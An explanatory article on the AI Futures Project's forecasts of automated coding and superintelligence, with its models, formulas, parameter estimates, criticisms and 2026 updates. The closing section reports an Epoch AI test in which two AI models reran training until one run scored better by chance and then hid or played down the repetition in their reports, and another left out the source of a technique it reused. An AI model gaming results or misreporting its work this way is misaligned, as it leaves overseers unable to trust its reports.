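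Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Research effort also depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In simplified form,

$$X = \left(a\,C^{\rho} + (1-a)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad R = T X, \qquad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}, \qquad E = C_{\text{train}}\,S.$$

$X$ is the output of experiments. $C$ is the compute for experiments and $L$ is the coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. $T$ is research taste and $R$ is research effort. $S$ is software efficiency, which gets harder to improve as it rises, and $E$ is effective compute. As $E$ grows, AI can do more of the coding and its research taste improves, which raises $R$ again.

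The value of $\rho$, about −0.155 at the median, makes experiments depend on both inputs. Even unlimited coding labour can't speed up research indefinitely, because the company still has only so many chips. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour was 2 to 201. With a value of 20, close to the interval's geometric mean, the formulas give the following results if research taste stays fixed:

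| Share of coding that AI does instantly | Coding labour | After the square root | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 percent | 32 times | 5.6 times | 1.8 times |

So in the December model, AI could take over most coding without doubling the pace of research. In the April models, AI was already speeding up research about threefold by the halfway point to a superhuman coder.

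Diminishing returns then reduce the effect of any speedup. At Lifland's median settings, $\beta$ is about 0.315, so after a tenfold improvement in software, the company needs about twice as much research effort ($10^{0.315} \approx 2.1$) to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

The model uses the time horizon only to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. It first simulates progress without AI assistance to convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. It then extends that trend to the required horizon and takes the effective compute at that point as the requirement. The Automated Coder arrives when the full simulation, which includes AI assistance, reaches that amount, so AI assistance brings the date forward without changing the requirement.

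### The inputs and what became of the gaps

Some of the model's 33 parameters rest on data, but the AI Futures Project describes the others as "intuitive guesses". A user can fix every parameter to get one trajectory, or sample the uncertain ones thousands of times to get a distribution of dates. These are some of the most important inputs:

| Input | Published value or range |
|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | Lifland's median is 5.5 months |
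| Change in difficulty from one doubling to the next | Lifland gives 90 percent to superexponential growth and 10 percent to exponential or slower growth |
| Horizon required for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median is 125 years; Kokotajlo's is lower |
| Present speedup of software research from AI | Lifland's median is 1.1 times |
| Research speedup from unlimited coding labour | 90 percent interval of 2 to 201 times |
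| Value per experiment of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile | 3.7 times that of a median researcher |

The forecasters specified correlations between the parameters that determine how fast AI improves at coding and those that determine how fast its research taste improves. These correlations make an early Automated Coder more likely to be followed by rapid progress towards superintelligence. The April model similarly included correlation among its gaps.

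Lifland's weight on superexponential growth doubled from 45 percent in April, but the new category is very broad. On AXRP he pointed out that it includes runs in which each doubling requires 1 percent fewer orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute than the last. Over 19 doublings, that reduces the total orders of magnitude required by only 8 percent compared with exponential growth.

The required horizon now covers most of the separate gaps. An AI that completes projects lasting many years can presumably handle large codebases, poor feedback and several projects at once, so the forecaster doesn't estimate a time for each. The definitions still cover part of the cost gap, because a task counts towards the horizon only if the AI completes it at least as efficiently as a person. A user can add a further gap in effective compute after AI reaches the required horizon.

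Lifland's 125-year requirement is 12.5 times the one in his April time-horizon model, a difference of 3.6 doublings. As before, using a single requirement avoids adding overlapping gaps but hides the judgements behind it. A forecaster who thinks poor feedback will delay AI by two years now has to express that as a longer required horizon, and how much that moves the forecast date depends on the growth curve.

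### Why the superhuman coder moved five years later

The new model can also forecast the superhuman coder, so it can be compared directly with the April models. With every input at Lifland's median, the April time-horizon model gave January 2027 on its superexponential curve, and the new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of these five years to weaker help from AI and about one each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute needed for experiments.

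Most of the new parameter estimates concern the time horizon. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay comes from METR's 80 percent horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier medians implied. That calculation excludes the strong 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR (2026) estimated at about 4 hours 49 minutes. The AI Futures Project said its views had changed more because of modelling changes than because of new evidence.

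The largest delay comes from the change in how AI research assistance is modeled. The April model left out diminishing returns and overestimated AI's effect in the years before the superhuman coder. The interpolation bug caused about half of that overestimate. The rest came from the intended formula, which was also more optimistic than the new model.

The April model also counted only labour as an input to software progress, so in the model a company that coded ten times faster needed no more chips to test its code. The December model corrects this omission, which critics had raised by citing Amdahl's law, by adding experiment compute as an input.

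One year may be too low an estimate of the delay from slower compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a theory in which time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, it puts a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation does. The two delays aren't directly comparable, because they concern different milestones and start from different trends. But if the theory is right, research staff and AI coders can make up for less of a compute slowdown than the AI Futures Model assumes.

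The four delays are rounded, and their sizes probably depend on the order in which the changes are applied. For example, a slowdown in compute growth matters more if weaker AI assistance has already pushed the milestone into the 2030s. The total delay also depends on which version of the April model it is measured from. It is three and a quarter years when measured from the exponential version, which gave September 2028.

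The single-date forecasts moved later, but the distributions still overlap. The new model gives a 9 percent chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the April model's median.

### Kokotajlo's tests of the growth curve

Assuming purely exponential growth moved the Automated Coder forecast under Kokotajlo's settings from 2029 to 2034, and then assuming a doubling time of about 4 months moved it back to 2030.

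The table shows why, using a simplified calculation of the months needed to get from a half-hour horizon to each of three possible requirements. The calculation assumes that effective compute keeps growing at its present rate, and it leaves out both AI speedups and the later slowdown.

| Growth of the time horizon | One month of work | 10 years | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 5.5 months, each doubling 8 percent easier | 35 | 50 | 55 |
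| Exponential, doubling in 5.5 months | 46 | 84 | 104 |
| Exponential, doubling in 4 months | 34 | 61 | 76 |

For a 10-year requirement, exponential growth adds almost three years, and the faster doubling time removes about two of them. The delay is larger in the full model, probably because the extra doublings fall in years when compute and staff grow more slowly.

Kokotajlo didn't think he could change the growth curve without also reconsidering what a horizon means. Under the usual interpretation, a company should use an AI for coding tasks shorter than its horizon and a person for much longer ones. A horizon that grows exponentially never becomes infinite, so under this interpretation AI would never outperform people at tasks of every length. Someone who expects exponential growth must therefore mean something slightly different by a horizon, and might choose a different requirement for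 the Automated Coder. The 2034 date is based on a requirement that Kokotajlo chose with the usual interpretation in mind.

He also doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was an early sign of a superexponential curve. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expected to grow superexponentially. He thought a better explanation was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could not keep expanding it at that rate once it used most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average. It had not done so by November 2026, when the recent doubling time was about 3.6 months.

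### Adjusting the output by judgement

Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 in the model and mid-2032 in his all-things-considered forecast. His final 80 percent interval ran from 2027.5 to 2085, with the upper end raised from the model's 2062. He chose a later median mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model assumed.

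He had made a similar adjustment in April, and by December he thought his adjusted date looked better than the model's. This is evidence for allowing for errors in the model, but it is only one case. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

The upper end is so late partly because progress slows in the model's later years. A run that doesn't reach the milestone while compute and staff are growing rapidly can take decades more to get there. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that evidence for a later date could easily widen it for this reason.

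For his own forecast, Kokotajlo moved the model's Automated Coder median from 2029 to 2030. He also widened the distribution, giving a 9 percent chance of very rapid progress by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance of no AGI by 2050. He felt intuitively that coding automation was less than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he suspected that this intuition was wrong and mostly deferred to the model.

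He also gave some weight to a much simpler method, extrapolating revenue. Leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This only weakly supports the model's dates, since fast-growing companies normally slow down long before reaching that size, but it doesn't depend on time horizons.

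### The takeoff simulation of April 2025

The April timelines models stopped at the superhuman coder. A separate simulation by Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the takeoff, the time from that milestone to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. For each gap in another chain, they estimated how long people would take to cross it without AI assistance or more computing power, then divided that time by a rising progress multiplier.

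The chain's two intermediate milestones were a superhuman AI researcher and then a superintelligent one. The superintelligent researcher's lead over the best researcher at the company is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.

| Gap | Time for people alone: median (80 percent interval) | Multiplier | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15 percent chance of no gap, otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
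| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the gap crossed. If people alone would need $H$ years, and the multiplier goes from $m_0$ to $m_1$, the calendar time is

$$t = H\,\frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}.$$

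For the second gap, $19 \times (0.04 - 0.004)/2.303$ gives 0.3 years, which matches the simulated median. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the third gap. It gives 0.4 years for the first, but the 15 percent of runs without that gap lower the simulated median to 0.3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought closing the first gap, the missing research skills, might require only new training environments, which people could build in about two years. It might instead require much more effective compute or a scientific advance, either of which could take about five years. FutureSearch's forecasters expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and 1 year for the second.

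For the second gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of all research so far improves AI researchers by the same factor. They took ten years of past research as the amount needed to match the company's median researcher. If reaching the best researcher takes $x$ more years, going twice as far beyond that takes

$$H = (10+x)\left[\left(\frac{10+x}{10}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

With $x = 5$, the formula gives 19 years. Their 80 percent interval for $x$ was 1 to 25 years, for which the formula gives 2.3 to 394 years, close to the published range. The uncertainty grows because a slow first step implies steep diminishing returns on the next one. The same reasoning applied to the third gap puts its upper end at a million years.

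The later multipliers were based on little evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone had the best researcher's taste instead of the median researcher's. Two such improvements give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For ASI they guessed a further factor of 8.

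In total, the simulation reduced more than a century of human research to about a year. Starting from March 2027, it put ASI in April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to after 2100. The interval reflects uncertainty in the human-only times but not in the multipliers, which were the same in every run. The simulation also held computing power fixed, so a run with severe diminishing returns could stall for decades.

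### When successive doublings get faster

The new model continues the same simulation past the Automated Coder milestone, with growing compute and uncertain speedups. Forecasters no longer have to estimate how long humans alone would take to close each gap. Once AI has taken over coding, further progress in the model depends mainly on compute and on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

Whether progress accelerates depends on $b$, the ratio between the time one doubling of the progress multiplier takes and the time the previous one took. If $b$ is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. In the April simulation, each doubling of all past research produced $r$ doublings of the multiplier. The next doubling of the multiplier therefore needed $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, but research was going twice as fast:

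$$b_{\text{April}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

April's settings gave $b$ values between 0.64 and 0.78, or roughly 0.7. The new model has a similar formula for the case where only research taste improves and both compute and coding stay fixed. Let $m$ be the number of doublings in research taste that AI gains from one doubling of effective compute. A doubling of taste then requires $1/m$ doublings of software efficiency, each of which makes further improvements harder by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. Research also becomes twice as fast, so

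$$b_{\text{new}} = 2^{\beta/m-1}.$$

At the median settings, $\beta$ is 0.315 and $m$ is 0.248. This gives a $b$ of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. Ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first, compared with 3.2 times when $b$ is 0.7.

At the median, though, AI's taste would only need to improve 27 percent faster with effective compute for $m$ to equal $\beta$ and the doublings to stop slowing down. Both numbers are uncertain by much more than that. In 38 percent of runs, $m$ is larger than $\beta$, so progress accelerates from better taste alone. In 17 percent of runs, it accelerates at least as strongly as in April.

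The AI Futures Project attributed most of the change since April to its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, improves. It now bases that estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. This is better than having no data, but taste may not improve at the same pace as those other abilities. The model must also extend human differences in taste far beyond the best person. By its formula, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher gets about 50 times as much from each experiment, before allowing for any limit. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the formula within the human range, but nobody has evidence of its accuracy that far outside it.

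Runs without this acceleration can still reach ASI because the company keeps adding compute. The new model therefore produces fewer extremely fast or extremely slow takeoffs than the April simulation. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26 percent chance of ASI within a year of the Automated Coder and 43 percent within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In January 2026, his median date for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for AI that beats top experts at almost everything was a year and a half earlier than the model's.

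Runs that automate coding early are also more likely to have a fast takeoff. Among runs with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent accelerate more strongly than April's median, twice the proportion among all runs. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this relationship was right, because a company that automates coding later will have far more chips by then, which could make its takeoff very fast.

### Criticism of the new model

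The curve that titotal had criticized in June remained the most disputed part of the model, because the date of the Automated Coder still depends heavily on it. METR also questioned what a horizon of several years means. METR's tasks are all self-contained, but most projects that last months involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks that could show which.

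In comments on the announcement, a physicist argued against infinite horizons. He or she reasoned that a software engineer might do about ten years of uninterrupted coding in a career, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Chess programs likewise kept improving after they passed the best players, without becoming infinitely good. The physicist expected exponential growth to continue and thought a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo agreed that this view was reasonable and said the model could represent it.

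Someone who rejects superexponential growth, the most controversial part of Lifland's forecast, can still get an earlier date than his by also rejecting his requirement of 125 years. In the simplified table above, exponential growth to one month takes 46 months, while superexponential growth to 125 years takes 55.

Another reader thought the requirement was too high because METR had measured AIs with basic tools. The reader argued that better software around the AI could divide a long project into pieces and check each one, and that the AI might be able to build that software itself. Lifland replied that METR had since tried other tools and become more confident in its measurements. He agreed that the point might justify a somewhat lower requirement, but he had not estimated how much lower.

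A third criticism was that the forecast offered too few near-term tests. One reader asked whether anyone could prove it wrong before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended, and wanted dated predictions for smaller milestones. Regular updates partly meet this objection because they show which evidence changes the forecasters' estimates. In the first update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had fallen to mid-2028.

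Kwa's simpler alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), relates effective compute directly to the share $f$ of AI research that AI can automate:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/E_{50})^{-v}}, \qquad \text{labour speedup} = \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Here $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the work, and $v$ measures how readily better AI leads to more automation. The automated share of the work approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off above 100 percent, by default at 105, so that AI can automate every task. Kwa found the 105 percent figure somewhat arbitrary.

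Kwa's model avoids the disputed growth curve, but $v$ is also hard to estimate. He put $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation then requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 240 million. At his starting growth rates, 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years if those rates held. He suggested estimating $v$ from repeated studies of how much AI speeds up real work, which would at least measure something closer to research automation than a time horizon does.

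Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. One reply said his model gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation by 2040. That probability is high partly because he drew his inputs independently from triangular distributions, which have fixed ends and no long tail, so very slow runs are rare. By contrast, Lifland's 90th percentile for Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, was 2062 even before he adjusted it.

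## 2026: new data, new measures and forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later with the December 2025 model, then earlier again during 2026. By November, some of its forecasts were close to the dates in the AI 2027 scenario. The table shows the authors' all-things-considered medians for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
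| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### April: faster doublings and a lower requirement

In April the model still used only the time horizon trend to set the capability required for an Automated Coder. METR had revised its measurements in January and had since tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

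The shorter doubling time probably accounts for most of the shift in Kokotajlo's median. The simplified calculation used above for the December model starts from a half-hour horizon and makes each doubling take 8 percent less time than the last. Shortening the first doubling from 5.5 months to 4 reduces the time needed to reach a three-year horizon from 47 months to 34. Lowering the required horizon to one year then saves another 2 months. The total saving of 15 months is close to the actual shift of a year and a half.

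Part of the change in doubling time came from revisions to the benchmark. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR had added tasks that take humans longer and removed flawed ones, which made the trend through the same AIs steeper. The new AIs then continued that steeper trend. The AI Futures Project also cited evidence from outside the benchmark, such as the coding tool Claude Code reaching more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. It gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner.

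### August: extrapolating the coding speedup

The time horizon has two weaknesses as an anchor for the model. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about how superexponential the trend will be. One of the authors said in a comment on the April update that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up coding would be significantly better. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added this trend in August, along with one based on company revenue.

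The simplest version has three parameters. Let $u_0$ be the present coding speedup, $u_{AC}$ the speedup at which AI could replace the coding staff, and $D$ the doubling time of the speedup minus one. The excess over 1 grows exponentially, so the waiting time is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a present speedup of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The speedup's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time to another value mentioned in the update.

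| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present speedup of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speedup of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The threshold of 32 is the full model's median. Kokotajlo used 20 because the full model doesn't account for AI being less efficient than people at some coding tasks. The choice between 20 and 32 moves the date by less than four months. By comparison, Lifland's December median for the required time horizon, 125 years, and Kokotajlo's April median, one year, are seven doublings apart. Even the present horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on large programming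 tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

The shape of the curve also matters less, because so few doublings remain. If each doubling of the excess took 8 percent less time than the last, the 21 months would become 19. The same change shortens Kokotajlo's time-horizon calculation from 48 months to 32.

A reader objected to the threshold because AI could make programmers much faster and still produce nothing without them, in which case no speedup would justify dismissing them all. The December model's formula partly supports this objection, because coding labour rises 20-fold when AI instantly does 86 percent of the tasks, with people still doing the other 14 percent. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually do every task, so a large speedup indicates that full automation is near. A forecaster who expects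 some tasks to resist automation should set the threshold much higher.

### How fast programmers work with AI

The present speedup is now the most uncertain of the three numbers, and the evidence on it conflicts. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits. These are speedups of 1.22 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thought the true figures could be much higher, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

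Self-reports are far higher. Anthropic's staff gave a geometric mean of 4 in April 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and thought it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by measuring how much code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was 8 times the 2021–2024 level. He inferred that researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, estimates the speedup of research engineering at 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 at the time of writing.

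The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. Between September 2025 and April 2026 the reported speedup went from 1.25 to 4. Its excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold in seven months, a doubling time of about 2 months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the AI Futures Project counted the time the company would have needed to reach that level on trend, which gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought growth was slower.

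He argued that staff probably overstate the speedup, but that this would change the doubling time only if the bias was growing. This is true if they exaggerate the excess over 1 by a constant factor. But if they exaggerate the whole speedup by 20 percent, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.33, and the excess grew 56-fold instead of twelvefold. The calculation is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the first survey. That survey was also a different kind, since its figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

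Another survey gives a slower trend. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The excess over 1 doubled in about 7 months during the first year, but their forecast for the second year implies a doubling time of 20 months. With Kokotajlo's other two parameters unchanged, a doubling time of 7 months gives early 2029, and 20 months gives 2033. The value of work isn't the same as coding speed, and people may forecast it badly. Even so, the five-month doubling time is a judgement based on sources whose estimates differ by a factor of ten.

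### Revenue and the mixture of three anchors

The revenue anchor fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to AI capability. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder.

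That guess is much harder than the one about the speedup. The authors expected revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 15 months. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that most of the recent acceleration in revenue came from Anthropic, whose growth might fall to the industry average now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

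Each anchor is a different way to set the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, so each produces a separate distribution of arrival dates. The authors combine the three distributions into a mixture by taking a weighted average of their probabilities of arrival by each date. Each author chose his own weights and put the largest weight on the speedup. For example, if the three distributions gave a 70, 60 and 50 percent chance of arrival by some date, weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter would give 62.5 percent.

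The three anchors gave very similar dates. A mixture doesn't become narrower when its parts agree, so this agreement didn't increase the calculated forecast's confidence. Kokotajlo made his final forecast slightly more confident by hand. He was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the Automated Coder's requirement is set, all three anchors use the same simulation, with the same growth in compute and staff and the same effect of AI on research. An error in any of those would move all three dates together. The speedup and revenue trends both draw heavily on Anthropic, and much of its revenue comes from the coding tools that produce the speedup. One person chose all the parameters, after publishing a forecast for the milestone in April. The authors acknowledged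 that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland saw the simple model's results before choosing his speedup parameters. The agreement does show that Kokotajlo's forecast no longer depends on the disputed growth curve for time horizons.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same evidence and the same model, but they were still two years apart.

| August forecast of the Automated Coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
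|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These figures are from the charts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which co-author Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. The three forecasters nearly agree about the earliest plausible dates, and they disagree mostly about how long the milestone could take if it doesn't arrive soon. When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland hadn't converged, one of them replied that this was causing him increasing angst.

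The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The authors hadn't made this clear before, and some of them had been making different assumptions. They also corrected a calculation that had made the model's dates too early. The model had used the current pace of progress as the pace without AI help, then added AI help on top.

### November: progress inside Anthropic

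Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased AIs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its AIs at about twice its historical rate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including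 other companies' AIs gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took from these estimates an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. Two simple ways of dividing up the acceleration both give about that figure. AI's share can be 80 percent of the gain over the historical pace, or 80 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale:

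$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72, \qquad 2^{0.8} = 1.74.$$

The result depends on both of METR's numbers. The next table uses the first formula, with AI's share at 80 percent and at 50 percent.

| Estimate of the total speedup | AI's share 80 percent | AI's share 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all companies' AIs) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
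| 2.9 (highest of METR's alternative analyses) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires a much larger speedup of the researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If software and training compute each supplied half of progress before, as the April models assumed, doubling the overall pace requires tripling the pace of software progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally to software research, tripling its pace requires nine times the labour. Because of diminishing returns, the labour speedup must also keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the researchers' speedup at 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

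For an overall speedup of 1.7, the same steps give a software speedup of 2.4 and a labour speedup of about 6, before allowing for diminishing returns. The labour figure is far above the coding speedup of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed in August. If the three-parameter model uses a speedup of 6 in November 2026 and keeps his threshold and doubling time, it gives 1.9 doublings and an Automated Coder in about September 2027, eight months earlier than before.

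### From 1.7 to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The November update forecasts the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than employ the best researchers in the world and go without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the authors, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now expected it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on them.

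They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| December model, keeping only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
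| Extending self-reported labour speedups | Mid-2028 |

The first method reuses the Monte Carlo runs, discarding every run that doesn't match the new observation and taking the median date of the rest. Few runs remain, since even Kokotajlo's August settings gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The surviving runs have unusual combinations of inputs, and typically their AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the dates later, because the two speedups together imply slower growth than the surviving runs usually have.

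Filtering on 1.7 also treats a rough estimate as a known fact. If a result is very unlikely under a model and the measurement is noisy, the best estimate lies between the model's prediction and the measurement. Suppose the model's distribution for the speedup was lognormal, with a median of 1.25 and a 4 percent chance of exceeding 1.7. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which corresponds to 1.24 to 2.6 for AI's part. Treating that as a 90 percent range around 1.7 and combining it with the model gives a best estimate of about 1.4. A reasonable reply is that such an unlikely measurement shows the model's distribution was too narrow, but then it is odd to take a date from the same model's rarest runs.

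The other methods depend less on the 1.7. Extending research taste assumes the recent pace will continue, whether or not AI caused it. The last two methods in the table use Anthropic's data and would have given late 2027 and mid-2028 without METR's report. Someone who rejected the 1.7 but trusted Anthropic's figures would expect the milestone perhaps half a year later. Someone who also distrusted those figures would have much less reason to move from the August forecast, because almost all of the new evidence comes from Anthropic.

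Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that the private case is stronger than the public one, though METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released AIs could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He also thought forecasters shouldn't have been so surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

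Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4 from all companies' AIs. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its AIs may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' AIs. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic.

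### Tests in which AI did poorly

In October, Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to improve on a strong existing method. They compared the results with a recent technique developed by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

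On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. Its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports hid or played down the repetition. Newer AIs that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique, but it didn't mention where the technique came from.

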